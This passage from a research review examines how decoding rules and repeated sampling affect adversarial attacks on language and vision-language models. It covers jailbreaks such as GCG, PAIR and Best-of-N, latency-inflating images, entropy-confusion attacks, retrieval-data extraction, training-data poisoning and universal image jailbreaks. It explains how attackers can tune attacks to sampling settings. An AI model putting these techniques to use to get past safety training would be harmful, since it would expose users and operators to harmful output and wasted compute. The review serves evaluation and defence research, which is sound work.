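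Training code often reports the loss averaged over tokens, which can hide a low probability of sampling the whole sequence. In this example the average loss is only 0.05, but the sum over the 50 tokens is 2.56, so the probability of sampling all of them is e^(−2.56), or about 8%. To raise that to 90% at temperature 1, each token would need a probability of about 0.998, whereas 0.51 would be enough for greedy decoding.

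An attack can also succeed under sampling when it fails under greedy decoding. In the earlier "not sure" example, greedy decoding never produces the target, but sampling at temperature 1 produces it in about 28% of attempts (0.30 × 0.95), which matters if the attacker can try several times.

Lowering the usual loss L makes the target more likely under sampling, at least for the prompt used in the optimisation, so the loss itself does not favour greedy decoding. An attack becomes tuned for greedy decoding when the attacker stops as soon as greedy decoding produces the target, or chooses among images by their greedy success rate. Further steps would leave the greedy answer unchanged but could make sampling produce the target much more reliably.

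### Early errors and cut-off tails

The position of a low-probability token doesn't affect the chance of an exact match, because the product of the token probabilities is the same in any order. Position matters when part of the target is already useful to the attacker, because a wrong token near the end leaves most of the message intact. A wrong first token may lead to a completely different answer. In the 50-token example, sampling at temperature 1 produces on average the first 17 or 18 tokens of the target before departing from it.

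The attacker also has no control over what follows a wrong token, because the loss covers only contexts in which all earlier tokens were correct. The first token is often a weak point too, because the attack has to override the model's normal answer there, whereas later tokens can follow from the words already written.

Top-p and top-k sampling reduce the risk of sampling a non-target token by removing unlikely tokens. Under top-p sampling, the target token is the only one left whenever its probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the 50-token target at 0.95 per token therefore appears every time, as under greedy decoding. If each token instead had a probability of 0.89, just below the threshold, and one rival had the rest, the rival would stay in the set at every step, and the full target would appear in only 0.3% of attempts.

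The effect of top-k sampling depends on how many other tokens could be sampled instead of the target. With k = 10, it removes nothing if there is only one such token, so the attack's success rate stays at 8%. If 50 equally unlikely tokens share the remaining 0.05 probability, it removes 41 of them and the success rate rises to 62%.

Few published attacks that target exact text include enough detail to calculate how often they would survive sampling. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes VMA, an attack that optimises images to make four open VLMs produce chosen sentences, including the full name of a machine-learning conference. VMA succeeded in about 90% of trials on average over five prompts, ten images and ten targets, as judged by GPT-4o. The main text does not include the decoding rule or token probabilities.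 If a target had 15 tokens, each with probability 0.95, greedy decoding would always produce it, but sampling at temperature 1 would do so 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues also note that longer targets are harder to obtain, which is consistent with multiplying probabilities over more tokens.

### Goals that many answers satisfy

If an attacker accepts any answer from a set S, the probability of success is the sum over that set:

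P(success) = Σ P(a | x + δ, p), over all answers a in S

An attack that aims for one exact output fails if sampling changes any of the wording. Many outputs satisfy a broader goal, such as "any wrong answer" or "any answer longer than 1,000 tokens", so a random change of wording usually produces another output that satisfies it. Sampling therefore need not hurt such an attack, and it can help when the greedy answer is correct but many slightly less likely answers are wrong.

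In a test on text-only chess models, an attack tuned for greedy decoding also succeeded under random sampling, though it is easy to overestimate how much the attack contributed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, played against models trained to predict chess moves. Their strongest opponent assumed greedy decoding and chose legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. Any illegal reply counted as a success. On a model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent succeeded in about 39% of games under greedy decoding and 65% under top-k sampling with k = 4.

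Much of that gain is probably unrelated to the attack, because sampling made the model break the rules more often regardless of opponent. Against the same model, an opponent that played random legal moves improved from 11% to 25%, and one that played the legal moves the model gave the highest probability improved from 29% to 62%, almost level with the attack. Balogh and Jelasity write that all their attacks did better under top-k sampling, but their strongest one did slightly worse against models it already nearly always beat, falling for example from 97.2% to 95.8%.

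In another text-only experiment, an attack worked least well under greedy decoding, even though the goal was exact copying. *MARAGE* (2025) describes an adversarial string that makes a system repeat the private documents it has retrieved. With the same string on Llama-3-8B, the exact-match score was 0.65 under greedy decoding, 0.69 under sampling and 0.88 under beam search. *MARAGE* attributes the low greedy score to repetitive and nonsensical text. Beam search may do better because it is not tied to the most probable first token.

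Attacks that cause hallucination, where the model describes things that are not in the picture, also have a broad goal. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the weakness that their hallucination attack exploits. When InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 wrote long descriptions of unperturbed images, the sentences after the first few were less related to the picture under greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling. The weakness is therefore not specific to one decoding rule, but measurements on unperturbed images can't show how much hallucination the attack adds under each rule.

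### Attacks that make answers very long

Most direct tests of sampling on VLMs concern images that waste computing power by making the model write far too much. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, designed such an attack with sampling in mind. They argue that an objective tied to particular output tokens is unsuitable when the model's answer varies from run to run. Their loss has three parts, none of which names a target text:

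- The first lowers the probability of the end marker at every position in the answer.
- The second makes the next-token distribution flatter at every position.
- The third makes the hidden states of the generated tokens more varied.

Gao and colleagues compared four decoding rules on BLIP-2, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. For reference, they included NICGSlowDown, an older attack designed for smaller captioning models. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

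| Decoding rule | Clean, COCO | NICGSlowDown, COCO | Verbose images, COCO | Verbose images, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 | 195 | 324 | 352 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 10 | 306 | 437 | 470 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 8 | 208 | 293 | 373 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9, τ = 1 | 9 | 104 | 227 | 251 |

Verbose images work under all four decoding rules tested, producing answers at least 25 times longer than clean images do. Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the decoding rule, but the size of the effect does depend on it, since the COCO answers were almost twice as long under beam search as under nucleus sampling.

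The flattened distribution may explain why nucleus sampling gave the shortest answers. When many tokens have similar probabilities, nucleus sampling keeps a large number of them to reach a total of 0.9, and the end marker may be among them, while top-k sampling still keeps only the ten most likely. Average lengths alone aren't enough to check this explanation.

The experiment also doesn't quite test whether a greedy attack survives sampling. The loss is computed on tokens that the model generates, so the optimisation already depends on a decoding rule, and the default was nucleus sampling. The paper does not report whether the images were optimised separately for each rule.

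In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer comparison on newer models. Their images make a VLM answer the question normally and then continue with a long series of special tokens. Most applications hide these tokens from the user, who notices only a delay while the operator pays for thousands of them. The researchers optimise the images to reproduce the model's normal answer, follow it with 1,024 copies of a special token, and suppress the end marker throughout.

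GPT-4o wrote 60 questions for each of ten COCO photographs. Zhang and colleagues optimised each image on 40 of its questions and tested it on the other 20. They used 5,000 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 64/255, applied after the model's image preprocessing. They counted an attack as successful if the answer reached the 2,048-token limit.

| Model | Success, greedy | Success, sampling | Mean length, greedy | Mean length, sampling |
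|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1,543 | 1,076 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1,831 | 1,526 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1,495 | 1,427 |

The paper calls the second rule nucleus sampling, but it sets both the threshold and the temperature to 1.0, which makes it plain sampling from the model's full distribution. A lower threshold, such as 0.9, might well have preserved more of the attack's effect.

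Zhang and colleagues call the reduction slight. That is fair for Gemma3, where a difference of 0.04 over 200 image-question combinations could be chance, but on Qwen2.5-VL sampling removed more than a third of the successes. They also state that the sampled attack still produces much longer outputs than other attacks, although the table for this test contains only their own method and the other attacks' results come from greedy decoding.

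The average lengths indicate that when the attack fails, the model stops early. On Qwen2.5-VL, the 45% of sampled answers that reached 2,048 tokens account for 922 tokens of the 1,076-token average, so the rest averaged about 280 tokens. If the model had been equally likely to stop at any point in the hidden tail, these failed answers would have averaged nearer 1,000 tokens. By the same calculation, failed answers averaged about 420 tokens on MiMo-VL and 320 on Gemma3, not far above the 324 and 212 that these models wrote for clean images.

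Sampling therefore seems to stop the attack mainly near the end of the visible answer, where the model generates either the end marker or the first hidden token. Once the repetition starts, it usually continues to the limit.

Token probabilities may explain why an established loop is hard to leave. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tracked them during a similar attack and found that the attacker's token was the most probable one at every step. Its probability tended to rise as the answer grew, and its lead over the second most probable token widened. Changing the temperature rarely produced a different token. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used, had a small effect that soon disappeared.

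A higher temperature can still overcome this protection. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.9999 and one other token has the rest, a temperature of 2 lowers the repeated token's probability to 0.990, so the chance of sampling it 500 times in a row is below 1%. But sampling a different token doesn't stop an attack meant to lengthen the output unless that token ends the response. After any other token, the model may return to the loop.

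*LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which also uses a perturbed image to make VLMs repeat themselves, varied the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, outputs on COCO averaged 1,011 tokens for its images, compared with 310 for verbose images and 70 for clean ones. The paper also reports lengths above 1,000 tokens, close to the maximum, at the other temperatures.

A loop can also end without random sampling. When Zhang and colleagues kept greedy decoding but raised the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Evidently, some answers that had passed 2,048 tokens ended before 4,096, so at least some of the answers that seem endless are just very long.

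### Raising uncertainty instead of fixing an answer

An attacker can also make the model's next token hard to predict, without choosing any output. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, maximise the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = − Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.20. The five-word distribution in the earlier dog example gives 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five words.

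The attack computes the entropy H over the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the last position of a fixed prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. It uses PGD to increase the average H across several open models. The flattening term in the verbose-image loss also increases entropy, because it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which equals a constant minus the entropy. Gao and colleagues apply that term at every position of the answer and over the whole vocabulary. Used alone, the term lengthened BLIP-2's COCO captions from 9 to 140 tokens under nucleus sampling.

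Hoscilowicz and Janicki optimised a perturbation of a website screenshot on two LLaVA models, plus Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-2B. They divided the entropy for the perturbed image by the entropy for the clean image or for random noise, whichever was higher. The best average ratio was 5.1 with no limit on the perturbation, and 2.3 with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. On models left out of the optimisation, the best averages were 1.65 without the limit and 1.13 with it.

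A model can have higher entropy and still answer correctly. For example, it may be undecided between "A", "The" and "This" as the first word of an accurate description. If the most probable token stays the same after an attack, greedy decoding still starts the answer with that token, while sampling is more likely to choose a different one. The entropy ratio describes the distribution before any token is chosen, so an attack's effect on users has to be judged from generated answers, which depend on the decoding rule.

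The paper gives no decoding settings for those answers. The temperature in its formula is part of the loss and does not control generation. For commercial models, Hoscilowicz and Janicki used LMSYS Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with the prompt "Describe this image." With no limit on the perturbation, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and some others described scenes that were not there, Grok 4 refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 recognised the image as corrupted or noisy. At the limit of 0.01, the models described the website in the image correctly. The paper reports one outcome for each setting and no repeated trials, so it is unclear how often the same image would produce a false description.

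### Changing the prompt and the temperature together

Under sampling, the probability of producing the target is the product of its token probabilities, and a new prompt changes all of them. Suppose each token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.99 under the prompt used in the optimisation and 0.80 under a different prompt. Greedy decoding produces the target under both prompts, so the attack appears to transfer perfectly. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it 90% of the time under the first prompt but only 11% under the second. A greedy test can therefore miss most of the drop in success rate that a new prompt causes for a long target.

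For a short target, greedy decoding and random sampling can have similar average success rates even when their success rates differ on individual prompts. If the model gives the target "unknown" a probability of 0.6 under one prompt and 0.4 under another, where a different word is more likely, greedy decoding succeeds on the first prompt and fails on the second. Sampling succeeds 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, so both methods average 50%. Similar averages therefore do not show that each prompt produces the same answer every time it is sampled.

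*PoisonForge* (2026) found nearly equal average success rates under greedy decoding and sampling in a text-only setting, where the attacker corrupts the model's training data instead of its input. Across three models, the attack succeeded 38.4% of the time under greedy decoding and 38.9% under sampling at temperature 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. For individual attack configurations, the two rates differed by 1.8 percentage points on average. The sampling was mild, and the results don't show whether the same prompts succeeded under both decoding methods.

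We searched for studies that vary both the prompt and the decoding strategy in an image attack and found only one close match, *Hidden Tail*. *Hidden Tail* tests 20 new questions per image under two decoding rules, but it does not report separate results for the 40 questions used in the optimisation. We therefore can't tell whether sampling weakens the attack more on new questions than on those used in the optimisation. Apart from a temperature test on computer-using agents, discussed later, we found no comparison of greedy decoding and sampling for images meant to make a model output an exact text. The CroPA experiments used beam search, and their targets were only a few words long.

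An attacker may be able to find out which decoding rule a model uses. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, cites earlier research showing that someone with ordinary access to a model's programming interface can cheaply recover its type of decoding and the settings. For example, an attacker who knows that a service uses a top-p threshold of 0.9 can keep optimising until every target token's probability exceeds 0.9 under a range of likely prompts. According to the survey, security research often overlooks decoding.

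## Repeated sampling and what a single greedy answer misses

Suppose a perturbed image makes a model give a false one-word answer with probability 0.4, while the correct answer has probability 0.6. Greedy decoding always returns the correct answer, so the attack's measured success rate is 0. But a deployed model that samples its answers will give the false answer to about four in ten users.

Let q be the probability that a single sampled answer meets the success criterion. The probability that k independent answers all fail is (1 − q)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

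1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack has any-of-k success if at least one of k sampled answers meets the criterion. If each answer meets it independently with probability q, the probability of any-of-k success is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is 0.994 for q = 0.4 and k = 10.

| q | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.994 | >0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

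The formula applies only when each answer is generated separately from the same image, prompt and settings. If a user repeats the question in the same conversation, the earlier answers become part of the context and q changes.

The formula applies to one input at a time, so the success rate for a whole test comes from applying it to each input and then averaging the results. Suppose half the images in a test have q = 0.8 and the other half have q = 0. The average q is 0.4, for which the formula gives 0.994 with ten samples. But the first half succeed almost every time and the second half never do, so the true rate is about 0.5. Averaging q first can only overstate the rate, because extra attempts add less and less for an input that already succeeds often and nothing for one that cannot succeed.

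### Sampling and optimisation at equal cost

The most detailed test of repeated sampling under attack used text-only models. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested five existing jailbreak methods that rewrite or extend a request (AutoDAN, BEAST, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG and PAIR). They ran them on the first 100 requests of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, against four open models. Two were ordinary releases, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two were a Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence against harmful output, and a Llama 2 7B trained to return to a refusal even after it has started to comply.

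They sampled answers at temperature 0.7 with no top-p or top-k cut-off. A judge model called StrongREJECT gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows the success rate with one answer per request, then the rate when at least one of 50 answers had to succeed.

| Model | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
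| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.84 | 0.25 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.21 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.68 | 0.32 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.03 → 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, recovery training | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.37 |

The averaged formula can greatly overestimate how often repeated sampling succeeds. On the model with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded with 3% of single answers. If every request had q = 0.03, at least one of 50 answers would succeed for 78% of requests, but the measured rate was 12%. Evidently, most requests had a q very close to zero and a few had a much higher one.

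Generating fifty answers takes more compute than generating one, so Beyer and colleagues also compared attacks at equal compute, measured in floating-point operations. Sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points over the usual procedure of optimising for the full run and then generating one greedy answer. It also matched the usual procedure's results with up to 100 times less compute. Sampling is more efficient because optimising text takes so much compute. One GCG step uses about as much as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, so leaving out a single step of a 250-step run frees enough compute for more than 50 answers. Sampling at the end of the run or at intervals during it made little difference. BEAST and PAIR also benefited from sampling on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

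The ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer (attack success rates of 0.25 and 0.32) but less safe with 50 (0.73 and 0.65). With only 100 requests, chance could explain either difference. However, the success rate rose more for Gemma than for Llama 3.1 under four of the five attacks, which supports the paper's explanation that Gemma is more prone to rare but severe failures.

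Beyer and colleagues found that harm scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. During a GCG run, refusals became less common, but the share of harmful answers among non-refusals hardly changed on three of the four models. They could not explain why REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern, even though its objective rewards harmful content directly. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on their initial prompts. AutoDAN had little room to improve on the two ordinary models because its starting templates already worked well. For attacks that try many prompts and score an answer to each, part of the measured success may therefore come from the number of attempts.

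A single-answer test can also rank attack objectives wrongly. The same team tried an objective that maximises the entropy of the first token, similar to the one Hoscilowicz and Janicki used on images. In a separate run of GCG on Llama 3.1, this objective succeeded 29% of the time with a single answer, compared with 37% for the standard objective, which aims for a compliant opening phrase. With 50 answers, the entropy objective did better, at 84% compared with 79%.

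### Decoding settings or more attempts?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings could make safety-trained open models comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues described Best-of-N jailbreaking, which submits many randomly varied versions of one request and counts the attack as successful if any answer is harmful. Both approaches make many attempts, so a high success rate does not by itself show that any particular setting is dangerous.

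Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two effects. Huang and colleagues had sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and reported a success rate of 0.89 on a Llama 2 model, compared with 0.31 for GCG. The two rates measure different things because the GCG figure came from one answer per request, and a request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt (q = 0.01) has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

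In the new experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers per request at each decoding setting, using two Llama 2 models and the same 100 requests. The success rate for single answers stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests for which at least one of the 49 answers succeeded increased with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits.

Both results can hold because of how q is distributed over the requests. At higher temperatures, many requests that had usually succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes largely cancel out in the average of q, but not when a request counts as a success if any of its 49 samples succeeds. Under that count, a request whose q rises from 0 to 0.02 gains a 63% chance of success, while one whose q falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still almost certain to succeed.

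Other text-only experiments also found that sampling had small effects on single answers. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues measured an average success rate of 16.4% for greedy answers and 14.1% for individual samples, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested instructions hidden in text that a model reads. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate was 46.0% under greedy decoding, 48.4% at temperature 0.3 and 52.1% at 0.7, with overlapping confidence intervals. In *PoisonForge*, greedy decoding and sampling ranked the attack configurations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

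*Jailbroken* (2023) repeated three attacks on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with five samples per prompt, and found qualitatively the same results as under greedy decoding. The best attack succeeded in 84% of samples. For 97% of prompts, at least one sample from any of the three attacks succeeded.

Temperature matters most when someone can sample many answers. When Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 the plain HarmBench requests with no attack, a single greedy answer was harmful for 16% of them, and a single sampled answer was harmful for 12% at both temperatures tested, 0.7 and 1. With 1,000 sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 61% of requests at 0.7 and 71% at 1. Much higher temperatures lowered the rate because the answers became incoherent.

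Even so, many evaluations use almost deterministic decoding. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) set the temperature to 0.1 for all its models, including the Qwen3-VL series, and describes temperatures from 0 to 0.1 as typical in safety evaluation because they make results reproducible. At such temperatures, repeated answers to the same input tend to be very similar, so generating more of them reveals little about what the model would do at a higher temperature.

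For models that almost always refuse, testing one answer per request can give a very different result from testing many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five text-only models without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge scored 0.75 or higher for harm.

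| Model | One greedy answer | Any of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These probabilities matter even if no single attacker sends 10,000 requests. Angell and colleagues note that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. By the formula above, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

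Sampling this much is impractical for routine tests, so they developed a method for estimating small values of q. It samples from a version of the model altered to comply more often, then weights each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Using these estimates, they found that rewording a request with no adversarial intent could change q by several orders of magnitude. A greedy test would usually miss such a change, because it gives a score of 0 whether q is 0.0001 or 0.01.

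### Does any-of-k counting inflate success?

Any attack with a q above zero will eventually succeed if the attacker keeps trying, so a large k can make a weak method look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 2 and got an any-of-50 rate of 0.83. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 0.88 and many others below 0.6. The judges were not identical, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, but repetition alone clearly accounts for a large part of such rates.

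One reply to the objection is to compare procedures at the same compute budget. The 37-point gain meets this condition because both procedures used the same amount of compute. Another reply is to report k, the number of samples, so that readers do not compare an any-of-50 rate with a single-answer rate. Showing that an attack works also requires the rate for the unmodified request with the same k. For an image attack, this baseline is the clean image with the same prompt, sampled k times.

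The right k also depends on whether the attacker can ask again. Any-of-k suits a jailbreak, where the attacker can, but it exaggerates the effect of a planted image when each user gets only one answer. In that case, the share of users who receive the false answer is the average of q over their prompts.

Judge errors are a harder problem because false positives accumulate as the number of sampled answers, k, grows. If a judge wrongly marks a fraction f of harmless answers as harmful, a request that never produces a harmful answer still counts as a success with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For f = 0.01, this is 1% with one answer, 39% with 50 and 98% with 392. Missing a harmful answer does much less damage, because the judge may catch a later one.

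With 10,000 samples, even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would falsely mark 63% of harmless requests. Olmo's rate of 17.9% in the table from Angell and colleagues implies that the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's answers was at most about 1 in 50,000, if it was the same for all requests. This limit may not apply to the other models, since a plain refusal is easier to judge than an answer that discusses a harmful topic without giving useful help.

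Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that the judge had marked as harmful. The judge was correct on 59% of the greedy answers and on 54% of the answers from runs where it had marked only one of the k samples. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's any-of-50 rate on Gemma only from 0.73 to 0.70, because most successful runs contained several marked answers and only one has to be actually harmful for the run to count.

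This correction is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the judge's mistakes on different answers to the same request are independent. Under that assumption, three marked answers would all be wrong only about 10% of the time (0.46³), but a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of answer is likely to do so every time the model produces it. The corrected single-answer rates also do not match the stated precision. They are about 0.79 times the original rates instead of 0.59 times, so GCG's rate on Gemma should have fallen from 0.25 to 0.15, not to the reported 0.20. The any-of-50 rates remain far above the single-answer rates either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

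Randomness in the judge seems to be a smaller concern. In *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks on audio models, GPT-4o judged 1,080 answers once with greedy decoding and three times at temperature 0.5. The majority verdict of the three samples differed from the greedy verdict for 0.46% of answers, or about five. This test measures only the judge's consistency, so it would not reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

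### Several answers per image

The formula applies unchanged to images because it depends only on the probability that an answer meets the criterion. The argument about compute should hold too, although the numbers differ. An image attack gets its gradient from one forward and one backward pass, whereas GCG has to test hundreds of candidate texts at every step. Using the compute formulas from Beyer and colleagues, and assuming about 600 tokens for the image and prompt together, one PGD step takes about as much compute as generating seven answers of 256 tokens. The 1,701 steps in the replication of CroPA would then take as much compute as roughly 12,000 such answers, and sampling 50 answers at the end would add less than half a percent.

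A search for VLM studies that score several answers per input found two. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) optimised images and audio clips, starting from random noise, so that models would treat them as harmful instructions. They counted an attack as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful. By this measure, their highest success rates were 81.3% and 86.6% on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

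They also sampled five answers to the same adversarial inputs at each of six temperatures. At very low temperatures, the any-of-5 rate was only slightly above the average rate for single answers. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, the average rose a little and the any-of-5 rate rose much more. These optimised images and audio produced the same pattern as the text-only experiments. Because the attack starts from noise and has no limit on the size of the change, the result does not show how a small perturbation of an ordinary photograph would behave.

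*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It used harmful requests written into images or divided between image and text, rather than optimised perturbations. On one set of divided requests, the attack succeeded for 13.2% of requests in the main results. When the model generated three answers to each request, at least one succeeded for 38.6% of requests. Even if every request had a 13.2% chance of success per answer, at least one of three answers would succeed for only about 35% of requests, and for fewer if that chance varied between requests.

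The main results therefore probably slightly underestimated the average q. Sansoterra and colleagues report that success rates varied between runs, particularly on this set for the model without additional training. The judge agreed with human annotators on 80% of a sample of 100 answers. The defences still ranked in the same order as in the main results. Adding a safety prompt lowered the any-of-3 rate to 20.4%, and additional training lowered it to 7.0%.

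Neither study shows whether optimising a small perturbation makes a VLM's answers more harmful or only makes refusals less common, as GCG did on most of the text-only models. Repeated sampling is also untested for images meant to produce an exact text under a new prompt. When Single-P failed on 78% of trials with the target "unknown", the target may have had almost no probability under some prompts and 0.4 under others. Both cases count as failures in that experiment, which used beam search, but a user who sampled ten answers would almost never see "unknown" in the first case and almost always in the second.

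## Jailbreak inputs and attacks on computer-using agents

Jailbreaks and attacks on other people's software agents both need one image that works under many prompts. But many different answers from the model can count as a successful jailbreak, while an attack on an agent may need the model to output an exact string of commands.

### What "universal" means for a jailbreak image

A universal jailbreak image makes a model comply with many different harmful requests. To find one, researchers collect pairs of a harmful request pᵢ and a compliant answer Tᵢ, then add up the losses:

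minimise over x: Σᵢ L(f(x, pᵢ), Tᵢ)

This is the Multi-P sum with a separate target for each prompt. The image is then tested on requests left out of the sum. It only has to make the model comply, because the request supplies the subject of the answer, whereas a CroPA image has to override the question completely.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such images, which used three sets of pairs.

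| Dataset | Pairs for optimisation | Held-out pairs | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 416 | 104 | "Sure," and a restatement of the request |
| Anthropic HHH | 416 | 104 | Harmful replies, edited by hand |
| Generated | 48,000 | 12,000 | Detailed replies written by Llama 3 8B |

Held-out requests can still be very similar to the ones used in the optimisation. In AdvBench, every target answer follows the same pattern. The generated set covers 51 harmful topics with an average of about 1,200 pairs each, so most held-out requests were probably similar to some of the 48,000 used in the optimisation.

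Schaeffer and colleagues sampled answers from each model, had Claude 3 Opus rate them from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They also tried two purpose-built classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, but set them aside because they often disagreed with the verdicts. They don't report a temperature or top-p threshold, but they note that sampling alone made success rates fluctuate by about 10 percentage points, even without an adversarial image, so small differences between conditions mean little.

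### Success across requests, failure across models

The study covers more than 40 open VLMs. Most belong to Prismatic, a family that pairs different image encoders with different language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues built 18 of them with newer language models such as Llama 3. They optimised 512 × 512-pixel images, starting from random noise or a photograph. The attack could give each pixel any colour, so these results do not concern small perturbations.

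The first attacks targeted 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for within about 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on another model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

Next they optimised one image against all eight models in a group at once, and did this for three different groups. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on held-out requests but failed on every model outside that group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

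Some transfer appeared only between near-copies. The next experiments used models that started from identical weights and differed in one detail of their training.

| Model tested | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | – | about 87.5% |
| Same start, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
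| Same start, connector trained on its own first | – | no transfer |

These percentages are average ratings, so a score of 50% could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was rated halfway up the scale. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight near-copies of a model together, the resulting image scored close to the maximum on a ninth. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained on its own first. Attacking eight of its near-copies produced no transfer.

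An earlier paper, by Niu and colleagues in 2024, reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that images optimised on versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but they give several reasons to doubt the earlier one. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which would include nonsense, and they gave no success rates for the models without the attack. The rate Niu and colleagues reported on LLaVA, about 25%, is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. One published example of successful transfer was a fake news article written by LLaVA, but LLaVA wrote almost the same article when given the same request without an image.

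Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### Why the two kinds of transfer come apart

The group attacks sum the loss over requests and over models in the same way, yet the resulting image generalises to new requests but not to new models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attack has too many images to choose from. An image of this size has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions, whereas GCG, the text attack discussed above, chooses among roughly 10¹⁰⁰ strings. One image could therefore jailbreak each of eight models separately without containing anything that works on a ninth. That would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

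The image's freedom to vary can't fully explain why the attack works on new requests, because an image with that much freedom could also satisfy 416 requests separately and then fail on the next one. The larger number of requests probably helps, since changes that suit only a few of them tend to cancel out. The structure of the models matters too. In a design such as LLaVA's, the same language model processes exactly the same visual tokens with every request. If those tokens have pushed the model towards compliance on hundreds of requests, they will probably do so on a new one.

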